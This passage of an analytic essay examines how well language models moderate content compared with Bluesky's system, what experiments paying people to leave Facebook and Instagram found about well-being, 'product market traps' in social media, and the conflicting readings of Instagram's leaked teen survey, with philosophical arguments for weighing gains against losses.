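The paper concludes that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system because they do better on a score that gives the two columns equal weight. Gemini 3.5 found roughly 18 of the sample's approximately 27 violations but wrongly flagged about 15 permitted posts. Bluesky's system found only a handful of the violations but wrongly flagged no permitted posts. Gemini is better if missing a violation is at least about as bad as wrongly flagging a permitted post. Someone who cares much more about wrongful flags could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system.

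Bluesky wrongly flagged no posts in the sample, but this was probably luck, since it flagged so few. In a separate set of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations, the researchers disagreed with about one label in six. The models did much better on posts that resembled known violations but that Bluesky had missed. They found 84% to 88% of the violations, and 72% to 80% of their flags were correct. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities and other verified accounts.

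The most encouraging result is that the models agreed with the researchers more often when they received detailed rules, including the exceptions. With only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved that number. The definitions in Chance and Chang's audit, by contrast, did not change decisions.

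This may be partly because Majumdar and colleagues used newer models, but the two tasks also require different facts. A mastectomy scar is visible in a photograph, but whether a slur is affectionate depends on who is talking to whom, which a post often doesn't show. A platform could try to infer its users' race or sexuality to help it judge, but a record of this information would be at least as dangerous as a list of the bereaved.

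The models usually agreed. On posts that Bluesky had moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.78 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and they agreed more on the other posts. The two human judges scored 0.81 on a related measure, so the models were perhaps about as consistent with each other as people are. Some disagreements were about rudeness. Gemma often labelled a post rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen called it safe, citing an exception. Hart would have put such posts in the penumbra, and a more capable model will not necessarily find a right answer there.

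Engineers can instead show a model past decisions and ask it to follow them, much as judges follow precedents. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, the best version of this method performed as well as written rules on the random posts, but took about three times as long and cost about three times as much with the commercial models. *Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, acknowledges that the results depend on how accurate, complete, balanced and recent the collection of cases is. If a company had wrongly removed medical photographs for years, a model that followed its past decisions would keep removing them.

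*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects to using language models for moderation because moderation depends on context, time and intention, while a language model has learned from how people used words in the past. This objection is serious for new slang and reclaimed slurs, but much weaker for a picture of breast cancer symptoms, because its meaning will be the same next year.

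More capable models have therefore removed most of the difficulty in the Brazilian case. A current model can read a Portuguese title, examine eight photographs and apply a written exception to them, and would very probably have left the post up. Cost is also little reason to forgo such a check. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to run Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 posts, or roughly a cent per post. At that price, rechecking all 198,000 posts that the hypothetical classifier flagged would cost less than $2,500.

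A more accurate classifier still leaves open how many wrongful removals are worth accepting to catch one more violation, and whether the rule is a good one. Several people who sent comments to the Board argued that Facebook's nudity policy discriminated against women. Their objection would be just as strong if a classifier applied that policy to every woman on Instagram without making a mistake.

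## What happened when people were paid to leave Facebook

Eric Meyer and the Brazilian Instagram user both knew that software had treated them badly. It is harder to say whether a feed is good for someone who opens it every day and never complains. Economists usually answer by looking at what people choose. If someone spends an hour a day on Facebook, they presumably get more out of it than from anything else they could be doing. In the autumn of 2018, four economists tested that assumption by paying people to leave Facebook.

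Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited participants through Facebook advertisements that offered $30 in gift cards for a study of "internet browsing" and did not mention leaving the site. About 1.9 million people saw the advertisements, and 2,743 went on to name the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks, ending just after the US midterm elections on 6 November.

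The procedure gave people a reason to name their true price for leaving Facebook. A computer had already drawn an offer, which stayed hidden until the participant answered. If the offer was above the price the participant named, they left Facebook and received the full offer. If it was below, they stayed and were paid nothing. Someone who would leave for $60 but asks for $90 gains nothing when the offer is $102, because they would have received $102 anyway. When the offer is $75, they stay on Facebook unpaid, even though they would have accepted $75 to leave.

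In practice, almost every participant was randomly offered either $102 or nothing. The researchers picked $102 because a pilot study had suggested that many people would ask for exactly $100. About 61% of participants asked for less than $102. Of these, the researchers paid 580 to leave Facebook, while a similar group of 1,081 carried on as usual. In regular checks of public profile pages, the paid group's accounts were deactivated 90% of the time.

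### Four weeks without Facebook

| Outcome | Effect of leaving |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | 60 minutes a day less |
| Time with friends and family | Up 0.16 SD |
| Time watching television alone | Up 0.17 SD |
| Time spent on news | 8 minutes a day less |
| News knowledge | Down 0.19 SD |
| Political polarization | Down 0.16 SD |
| Subjective well-being | Up 0.09 SD |

People who left Facebook reported that they also used other social media less and spent the freed time offline, partly alone and partly with others. They also knew slightly less about the news. The control group scored 7.26 out of 10 on a quiz about recent events, and leaving Facebook lowered the score by 0.14.

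Polarization fell mostly in people's opinions on issues and in the news they saw. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican on questions such as free trade shrank by about 8%. The researchers found no clear change in turnout or in affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters rather than disagreement with their policies.

Subjective well-being here means people's own reports of how happy, satisfied, anxious or depressed they had been. On a happiness scale from 1 to 7, the control group averaged 4.47, and leaving Facebook added 0.12. The overall improvement in well-being was 25% to 40% of what therapy, group training and self-help programmes typically achieve. A survey would have suggested a much larger effect, since a simple comparison of heavy and light users in the same sample gave a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations,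 perhaps because unhappy people spend more time on Facebook.

About 80% of those who had left said leaving had been good for them. A month later, they reported spending 12 fewer minutes a day on Facebook's mobile app than the control group. That figure may be too high, because among iPhone users who read the number off their phone's settings, the reduction was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

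### The price of staying away

After adjusting the sample to resemble American Facebook users in general, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the median user would want $100 to leave for four weeks, and that the mean was $180. Almost a fifth of the participants wanted more than $500. Multiplying the mean by 172 million US users gives $31 billion for four weeks, which a standard calculation would count as the benefit Facebook provides beyond what people pay for it.

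Before and after the experiment, the researchers also asked everyone how much they would have to be paid to stay off Facebook for another four weeks. People who had stayed on Facebook asked for more the second time, possibly because Thanksgiving was approaching, while people who had left asked for less. The difference was $14 to $18, or up to 14% of what the people who left had originally asked for. They had learned that Facebook was worth somewhat less to them than they had thought, but they still wanted a lot of money to stay off it.

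People demanded substantial payment to give up Facebook, then reported feeling slightly better without it. The selection of participants may partly explain this, because the results on well-being cover only people who asked for less than $102. Someone who wanted $500 might run a business through Facebook or have family on another continent, and the experiment did not test how a month away would have affected them. But among the people tested, those who asked for more did not systematically benefit less, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

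The prices are also unreliable. As soon as participants in the paid group learned that they would receive $102, they asked for much more to stay off Facebook for the next four weeks than they had just asked for the first four. Some explained, reasonably, that two months away would be harder to arrange than one. Others seem to have treated the $102 as a hint about what a month was worth. Allcott and colleagues also mention a survey by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in which people would pay a median of $1 a month to use Facebook but wanted $59 a month to stop.

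Converting happiness into money doesn't help. In this sample, an extra $10,000 of income was associated with only 0.027 standard deviations more well-being, so the gain from leaving Facebook was as large as the gap associated with about $30,000 of income. Someone who believed that leaving would do them that much good would not ask for $100 to do it. It is more likely that income has little to do with how happy people say they are, and that money and reported happiness measure different things.

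### A larger experiment found a smaller effect

Some of the same economists and researchers at Meta ran a much bigger version before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who enrolled. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only. Meta employees helped write the paper, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and the company could not block publication.

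Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to just above the 52nd percentile. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not pass the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance once they corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. (These are averages, and leaving may have helped some people much more than others.)

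Both effects are smaller than the one from 2018. The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger, though fewer than 1% of the users Meta invited completed it. The average psychological treatment in a recent review improved well-being by 0.27 standard deviations. The effect of leaving Facebook was about 22% as large, and that of leaving Instagram about 15%.

The 2020 experiment also used tracking software on some participants' phones, so it did not depend on people's memories of how they had spent their time. People who left Facebook spent around three quarters of the time they saved on other apps. People who gave up Instagram for the autumn spent all of the time they saved on other apps, mostly ones such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, which may be why giving it up made so little difference.

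### Three theories of well-being

Whether these results count for or against Facebook depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three groups, based on whether they define it as pleasure, as getting what one wants, or as having certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them.

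According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. A hedonist would conclude that leaving Facebook was only slightly good for the average participant. The best evidence for a hedonist is probably how people replied when the 2018 researchers texted them every day to ask how they felt at that moment, and those replies showed no statistically significant improvement. The largest effect was on life satisfaction, which is a judgement about one's life rather than a pleasant feeling.

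The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to have friends and do things, not just feel as if they did. A milder version of the same doubt applies to someone who is happier off Facebook because they never hear that an old friend is ill. Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine because they are attached to their existing life. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay.

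Desire theories hold that a person does well by getting what they want. On the simplest version, the prices show that Facebook was good for its users, since they wanted it enough to turn down real money. In Parfit's objection to this version, someone makes you addicted to a drug that gives no pleasure, and guarantees you a free supply for life. You wake every morning with a powerful desire for the drug and satisfy it at once. This adds thousands of satisfied desires to your life, but hardly anyone would think that your life had improved.

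A desire theorist can reply by counting only desires about one's life as a whole, or only those that would survive full information. Most people would rather not live as the addict does, even if the drug always arrives promptly. This reply makes the evidence on Facebook less one-sided, because 80% of those who left were glad they had. But by then they also knew what a month without Facebook was like, and the payment they required to give it up had fallen by at most 14%, so if informed desires are what matter, most of Facebook's apparent value remains.

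On the remaining theories, goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement benefit people even if they bring no pleasure. Participants who left Facebook knew somewhat less about the news but spent more time with friends and family. Someone who thinks friendship matters far more than being able to answer a news quiz will conclude that leaving was better for most of them. It was not better for everyone, since one participant, an introvert who was often alone, relied on Facebook for company and felt "very cut off" without it.

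Critics of these lists, including the philosopher Peter Railton, think it strange to call something good for a person if it doesn't appeal to that person at all. For example, it is hard to see why knowing who resigned from the cabinet should benefit somebody who has no interest in politics. Parfit suggested that the list and the person's response might both be necessary, so that what is good for someone is to take pleasure in things worth taking pleasure in. This answers the critics, but it also means that knowing less about the news harmed only the participants who cared about it.

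Allcott and colleagues say it is not entirely clear whether the surveys or the prices should take priority. A larger sample would make both more precise but would not help anyone choose between them.

### Worth using only because others use it

The price someone puts on leaving Facebook also depends on everybody else staying. If their friends arrange parties and share jokes there, a person who leaves alone will miss the invitations and the jokes. If Facebook did not exist, the friends would arrange their parties some other way.

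In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking American college students in 2023 how much they valued four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, whichever they used. The students considered three situations: leaving alone, leaving when the researchers had offered every other participating student at their university money to leave too, and having their account deactivated along with those of all the other participants. The researchers promised to carry out one of the campus-wide options at any university where they could recruit two-thirds of the students, so the answers might have real consequences.

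| Average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others have the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Students wanted money to quit TikTok if others kept using it, but on average they would have paid to get rid of it for everyone. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something to get rid of their platform for everyone. The paper calls this a "product market trap", in which people choose to use a product although they would be better off if nobody did. It resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them given what the others do, and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all acted differently.

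The calculation behind it is short. Take a world without TikTok as zero. Then

price of leaving alone = value of using TikTok − value of going without it while others use it

On average, the students would pay $24 to be rid of TikTok altogether, so using it was worth −$24 to them. They would have to be paid $55 to quit while others stayed, so going without TikTok while others use it was worth −$79 (−$24 − $55). TikTok makes the average user in this study worse off, but they use it because being left out would be even worse. Standard estimates miss this because they assume that a product can't hurt people who don't use it, which sets the last term in the formula to zero.

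When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they wished did not exist, the most common reason was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media*, a later summary for policymakers by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), adds that the average amount students would pay to shut TikTok down on campus rises from $24 to $43 when the calculation includes students who don't use it.

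The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps to check whether the students just disliked technology companies, or disliked watching other people stare at their phones. Students still valued the navigation apps when everyone would lose them together, so the method does not make every app look bad.

The sample is a more serious weakness. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and the final groups contained 371 and 235 users. People who refused may like the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The students also put a price on losing each app separately. Someone who would pay to close TikTok may be assuming that everyone would still be on Instagram.

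The trap explains why people stay on a platform they wish would disappear, but it doesn't fully explain the Facebook experiments. The people in those experiments left while nearly all their friends stayed, so they should have felt worse for being left out, but on average they felt slightly better. Either missing out is less painful than people expect, or people care about being included for reasons other than how it makes them feel. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that misperception may be part of the explanation.

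If fear of missing out keeps people on a platform, a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who aren't on it. The paper gives the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. The colour singles out friends who don't have an iPhone, without benefiting the iPhone's owner. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that similarly concludes that platforms can keep users without addicting them if leaving is worse than staying.

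### What clicks reveal

Naming a price for a month without Facebook takes more thought than the behaviour that ranking systems learn from, such as pausing on a video or tapping a headline, which people do almost without thinking.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that much research on recommender systems relies on revealed preferences and assumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one they find most rewarding. A common refinement assumes that people are more likely to pick an option the more they value it, but sometimes make random mistakes and pick a worse one.

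Real mistakes are more regular than that, and designers can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it by looking only at a record of their choices. Someone who opens an app forty times a day may love it or may be trying and failing to stop, and the log would look the same either way. In theory, the log is even compatible with the absurd hypothesis that the person always picks what they want least. To infer a preference from behaviour, a designer must first assume something about how people go wrong.

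In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan make one such assumption explicit. Their model gives each user an impulsive side, which wants the next post if it is tempting, and a reflective side, which wants it only if it is worth more than whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective side decides whether to use the platform, but once a session has started, the impulsive side can keep it going.

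Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A user opens an app late at night to see a friend's holiday photographs, which are worth 10 points to the reflective side. Each post after that subtracts 1 point, because the user would rather be asleep. After each post, there is a chance p that the impulsive side leads the user to view another. The user therefore sees p / (1 − p) further posts on average, which is four when p is 80%.

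| Feed | Chance of one more post | Average posts seen | Value to the reflective side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5 | 6 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 1 |
| C | 95% | 20 | −9 |

An A/B test that counted posts viewed would favour feed C, the only one that leaves the user worse off than not opening the app. A feed D with twenty posts, each of which the user was glad to have read, would produce as much engagement as C, and no amount of data on posts viewed could distinguish them.

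The decision to quit is more informative, since a user who can foresee how feed C will affect their evening may delete the app. A company could therefore pay more attention to whether people come back next month than to how long they stay tonight. But the students' answers about TikTok limit how much the company can learn this way, because people may come back only out of fear of missing out.

Another way to find out what people's reflective side wants is to ask them. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023, in the same study that tested a feed ranked by what users say they want. They collected tweets from 806 users' engagement-ranked timelines and tweets the same users would have seen in a chronological timeline. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which, and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

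Engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological timeline overall, by about 0.06 standard deviations, but worse on political tweets, by about 0.18. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Engagement was therefore some guide to what users wanted, but it failed on politics, where people are perhaps most likely to react to things they would rather not have seen.

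Stated preferences can also mislead. People may say they want serious journalism because it sounds better than gossip, and their answers may partly reflect tastes they acquired from the feed. A user who asks for less anger but keeps clicking on angry posts could be weak-willed or just giving the respectable answer. Milli and colleagues' results show that stated and revealed preferences differ, but they can't show which is more authentic.

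### Is it the platform's business?

If a platform ranks by what it thinks users would want on reflection, or by how they are likely to feel afterwards, instead of by engagement, a user might reasonably object that this is paternalism, or interfering with someone's choices for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with them, partly because most people understand their own circumstances far better than anyone else does. Year in Review illustrates how little a company may know about one person's life.

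The usual reply is that the platform already chooses what to optimise, and that a formula rewarding clicks favours users' impulsive side over their reflective one. Ginsberg and Burke, writing as Facebook employees in *Hard Questions*, said that the company demoted clickbait even though people often clicked on it, and moved close friends' posts up because users said in surveys that they wanted to see them. Few people complained that Facebook should have followed users' behaviour instead.

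This reply is right that engagement isn't neutral, but that doesn't entitle a company to pursue whatever it thinks is good for people. A company that demotes clickbait because users say they dislike it is following their judgement. If it demotes celebrity gossip because its staff consider gossip worthless, it is replacing the users' judgement with the staff's, and Mill's objection applies in full. It also matters whether users can switch the change off, because someone who can return to the old ranking in two taps has lost very little freedom.

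A company that tries to improve its users' lives can also be wrong about how to do it. Ginsberg and Burke argued that passive scrolling tends to make people feel worse, while interacting with friends makes them feel better, and that Facebook should therefore encourage interaction. The 2018 experiment found little sign of this difference, since leaving Facebook affected well-being about equally in people who mostly interacted and people who mostly scrolled. The score for "meaningful social interactions" was also meant to encourage interaction, and it may have rewarded quarrels.

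Paternalism is a weaker objection to restrictions that users want. In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill discussed factory workers who would all prefer a nine-hour day to a ten-hour one. None can get it alone, because anyone who leaves early while the rest stay will lose pay or the job. A law that limits the working day would act on the workers' judgement instead of overriding it. Students who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok are in much the same position.

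But 40% of the TikTok users in the study would not have paid anything to close it, and neither would 54% of the Instagram users. Closing the platform would take something away from many of them for the sake of others, and they could fairly object even if nobody claimed it was for their own good. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results particularly support a narrower measure: regulating the features that make it hard to stay away, such as those that widen the gap between people with and without accounts. This would make leaving easier without forcing anyone to leave.

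## How one Instagram survey supported two opposite verdicts

In September 2021, a newspaper and the company that owns Instagram drew opposite conclusions from the same survey about how the app affects teenage girls. Instagram may help some users and harm others, just as some students would gain and others would lose if a university could close TikTok for everyone on campus.

Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, quoted a 2019 slide from internal research that Frances Haugen had leaked to The Wall Street Journal: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Twelve days later, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that on 11 of 12 difficult issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls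 thought Instagram had made things better than thought it had made them worse.

The company's own presentation already contained both claims. *The Facebook Files on Instagram harms* (Marsden, 2021) lists the slides in order, and one headed "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse" comes directly before the slide about one in three girls.

### How the survey worked

The slide about one in three girls comes from the presentation "Hard Life Moments – Mental Health Deep Dive". People often confuse it with the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", which Facebook's researchers had shared a month earlier. The "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive" combined focus groups with a survey of British and American teenagers, and the Journal's figures on suicidal thoughts come from that survey.

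Facebook released both presentations with its own notes on the slides. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* described some of the notes as attempts to downplay the findings. That description is fair, but the notes also contain most of what outsiders know about how the research was done.

The researchers surveyed 22,410 Instagram users aged 13 to over 65 in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. According to Facebook, each user answered six randomly assigned yes-or-no questions about whether they had gone through a particular difficulty in the past 30 days. The difficulty didn't have to involve Instagram. Anyone who said yes at least once then answered further questions about one of the difficulties they had reported, including how Instagram had affected it. The possible answers were "a lot better", "a little better", "no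 impact", "a little worse" and "a lot worse", which the slides merged into better, no impact and worse.

Because of this procedure, fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the questions about body image and Instagram, an average of at most 25 per country. Some girls were also more likely than others to get these questions. A girl who said yes to only the body image question out of her six was sure to get them, while a girl who said yes to all six might be asked about other issues instead. The researchers did not correct for this, so the results probably under-represent girls with many difficulties, who may be the girls Instagram affects most.

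These are the answers of teenage girls who had each difficulty, as Raychoudhury reported them. (The shares who answered "worse" on body image and on suicidal thoughts are what remains after subtracting the other two.)

| Difficulty | Better | No impact | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
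| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

The Journal's "one in three" and Facebook's 22% and 45.5% are therefore all correct and come from the same row. Raychoudhury added that most girls with body image problems thought Instagram had helped or made no difference. This is true of 67.5% of them, but 78% thought it had made things worse or made no difference. Either side can claim a majority by counting the girls who noticed no effect, who are the largest group.

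So few girls answered that a much larger survey might not have found more saying "worse" than "better". The gap between the two was 10.5 percentage points. In a random sample of 150, chance alone could easily move that gap by about 12 points in either direction, and this sample was slightly smaller and not random. Facebook's score of 11 out of 12 has a similar weakness. Facebook concedes in its notes that among users of all ages, the difference between "better" and "worse" was too small to be meaningful on some issues, such as problematic use of the app.

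### One in three of whom?

Raychoudhury's main complaint was about the denominator, the group from which a percentage is calculated. One in three girls with body image problems is far fewer than one in three of all girls, and she accused the Journal of not making the difference explicit. But later in the sentence she quoted, the Journal explained that the slide was about "teen girls who experience the issues". The complaint fits Facebook's own slide better, because its heading left out that restriction. It also fits the article's headline, where the Journal called Instagram toxic for teen girls in general.

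The right denominator depends on the decision being made. A designer working on help for girls with body image problems should use the one in three. A parent or regulator who wants to know how Instagram affects girls in general also has to know how many have such problems. If half did, about 16% of all girls would have said Instagram made things worse.

Even that calculation has an important gap, because nobody asked the other half how Instagram affected their body image. If Instagram had helped a girl stop worrying about her body three months before the survey, she would have reported no such problem in the past 30 days and never reached the question about Instagram. A girl whose worries Instagram had started would have reached it. Surveying only people who currently have a problem therefore makes an app look worse than it is.

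The choice of denominator greatly affected the figures on suicidal thoughts. Wells and colleagues reported that among teenagers with such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of Americans traced them to Instagram. Facebook says in its notes that only 16 respondents had said so. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022), in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*, put the sample at 1,282 British and 1,221 American teenagers, so 16 is about 0.6% of the total. The slide's percentages were much higher because the researchers had left out everyone who reported no difficulties or thought that none of their difficulties had started on Instagram.

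*Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary by Fairplay, which was campaigning against an Instagram for children, dropped the restriction and gave the figures as 13% of British teens and 6% of American teens. Those percentages would have meant about 240 people in this survey, fifteen times the actual number.

About 22 million American teenagers logged on to Instagram every day at the time, so even 0.6% of them would be more than 100,000 people. Facebook reasonably warns that the data are too sparse for this kind of estimate.

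### Can people tell what an app has done to them?

Even if every teenage girl in the world had taken the survey, the results would only have shown what girls believed about Instagram's effect. To know the actual effect, a girl would have to compare her month with the month she would have had without Instagram.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescence, told NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, partly because adults and the media keep telling them so. She and her colleagues studied about 2,100 young adolescents and found almost no connection between their use of technology and measures of their distress. In *We Don't Have Good Data About Social Media Harming Teenagers*, Singal quotes Stuart Ritchie, who similarly objects to asking people what causes their own mental states.

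Facebook had tested one such belief. Teenagers in its focus groups said that seeing how many likes each post had made them anxious. When the company hid the counts in a trial called Project Daisy, its researchers saw no change in overall well-being. The teenagers had probably overestimated how much the counts mattered, but they were perhaps partly right. According to Fairplay's summary of another leaked study, hiding the counts reduced negative comparisons with other people by about 2%.

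People's reports about themselves are better evidence of an app's immediate effects than of its long-term ones. A girl who feels fine, opens Instagram and feels worse five minutes later has decent evidence of what it did to her. She is much less able to tell whether her month would have been better without the app, because she might have compared herself with others at school or on TikTok instead. In the 2020 experiment that paid people to leave Instagram, they moved all the time they saved to other apps.

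This objection counts against Facebook's verdict as much as the Journal's. Raychoudhury wrote that the research "did not measure causal relationships", but also used it to show that Instagram helps many teenagers who are struggling. If girls can't tell whether Instagram worsened their body image, they can't tell whether it eased their loneliness either. Facebook was more careful in its notes, where it cautioned readers not to over-interpret the good results on loneliness but added that "they should not be ignored". Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* quoted those last words as if they referred to the harm to body image.

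Sharp and Gerrard conclude in *The body image "problem" on social media* that the leaked findings provide "some support" for negative effects, particularly on teenage girls. That seems about right, because girls gave much worse answers about body image than about sadness or loneliness, and a general belief that social media is bad for teenagers would not explain the difference. This difference is a good reason to investigate body image first, but it is not nearly enough to call the app toxic.

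### Some teenagers gain and others lose

An average can be close to zero because an app hardly affects anyone, or because it helps some people about as much as it hurts others. In the British and American survey, teenagers who were dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say that Instagram made them feel worse, which hints at the second possibility. A less worrying explanation, given in Facebook's notes, is that unhappy people may say this about many things.

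Better evidence comes from following the same people over time. In a 2020 study by Ine Beyens and colleagues in the Netherlands, 63 adolescents reported their mood and recent social media use six times a day for a week. After browsing passively, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse, and the rest felt much the same. The study didn't ask anyone to explain their own moods, but something else could still have affected both mood and browsing. A week is also too short to show how a person's body image develops.

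Vicky Rideout, who studies young people's use of media, found a similar pattern in a nationally representative survey from 2021. In the survey, 43% of respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse. NPR reports that, in her research, social media seemed to have larger effects, both good and bad, on a small group of severely depressed teenagers.

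This would explain why researchers and doctors often give different accounts. Angela Guarda, who runs the eating disorders programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told the Journal that social media played a part in the illness of about half her patients. A population study that finds almost no average effect doesn't contradict her. She doesn't treat the teenagers for whom Instagram is harmless or helpful, and her patients are too few to change the average much.

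Reuters' *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes an internal document on more recent research at Meta, which compared how teenagers felt with what they had seen. In it, teenagers who said that Instagram regularly made them feel bad about their bodies had seen significantly more posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, included judgements about body types, or concerned disordered eating.

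The posts may have made the teenagers feel bad, or teenagers who already felt bad may have lingered on such posts, and the ranking system may then have shown them more. Both could be true. One 19-year-old told the Journal that after she searched Instagram for workouts, the app filled her recommendations with ways to lose weight and pictures of the "ideal" body. In a drug trial, everyone in the treatment group normally gets the same pill, but what Instagram shows people depends on how they respond, so the most vulnerable users may also see the most of these posts.

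Some of the girls who feel worst may leave little trace in a company's data. Loughborough University's *Teen girls feel pressure to be 'perfect' on Instagram*, published in 2026, describes a study led by Eleanor Kilroy in which many teenage girls avoided posting altogether. One had deleted the app because she was self-conscious, then returned but still hadn't posted anything. Quotations like hers show that a user who never posts may be unhappy, though they can't show how common this is. A count of posts wouldn't distinguish such a user from someone who just likes to watch.

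### Two feeds with the same average

Even with exact knowledge of who gained and who lost, someone would still have to weigh the gains against the losses to reach a verdict. Facebook's score of 11 out of 12 is a count of issues, so loneliness and suicidal thoughts have the same weight, no matter how many girls have each problem.

Counting girls is not much better, because the slides merged "a little" with "a lot". Suppose a little better counts as 1 point, a lot better as 2, a little worse as -1 and a lot worse as -2. The published percentages would then fit both a total gain of 11.5 points per 100 girls with body image problems, if all the improvements were large and all the deteriorations small, and a total loss of 43 points, if all the improvements were small and all the deteriorations large.

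Now suppose these measurements are perfect. An app has 100 users and two possible feeds. Compared with having no feed, feed A raises each user's well-being by 1 point, while feed B raises it by 3 points for 60 users and lowers it by 2 points for the other 40.

| Feed | Effect on 60 users | Effect on 40 users | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 each | +1 each | 100 | 1 |
| B | +3 each | −2 each | 100 | 1 |

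An A/B test that measured average well-being would find no difference between them.

A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by total well-being, would be indifferent too. If feed B raised the 60 people by 3.1 points instead of 3, a utilitarian would choose it, even though 40 people would be worse off than with no feed. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. Someone may sensibly put up with a painful visit to the dentist because they will enjoy healthy teeth later, but the 40 people get nothing in return for what they lose to feed B.

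Utilitarians can reply that almost every policy leaves somebody worse off, and that people who lose from one decision will usually gain from another. That is a good reply about bus routes, but it is less convincing about a feed if the same unhappy teenagers lose every time they open the app.

Another position, which Derek Parfit called the priority view, is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A verdict on the two feeds then depends on how well off people were to begin with, as well as on the feeds' effects. One way to give priority to the worse off is to add up the square roots of everyone's final well-being, so that going from 1 to 4 counts as much as going from 4 to 9.

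| Well-being without a feed | Score for feed A | Score for feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 5 | 244.9 | 239.0 |
| The 60 at 7, the 40 at 3 | 249.7 | 229.7 |
| The 60 at 3, the 40 at 7 | 233.1 | 236.4 |

Feed A scores higher if everyone starts equal, and its lead grows if the people whom feed B harms were already badly off. Feed B scores slightly higher if those people were the better-off group. Facebook's finding about dissatisfied teenagers and Meta's finding about eating disorders both suggest that Instagram is closer to the middle row. If so, the priority view gives a reason to change the feed even if most girls benefit from it.

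The same numbers can illustrate an objection to the priority view that Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised in 2009. Suppose the app has only one user, who starts at 5. Feed A will certainly raise her by 1 point, while feed B has a 60% chance of raising her by 3 and a 40% chance of lowering her by 2. Her expected well-being is the same either way, so someone who cared only about her would have no reason to prefer either feed. Feed A still has the higher expected square root, although there is nobody else whose claims could compete with hers. A defender of the priority view can accept this, but then can't explain the extra weight for the worse off by appealing to fairness between people.

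Many people also think that harming one person is worse than failing to give another an equal benefit. The philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. If each point lost counts double, feed A still scores 100, but feed B scores 20 (180 − 160).

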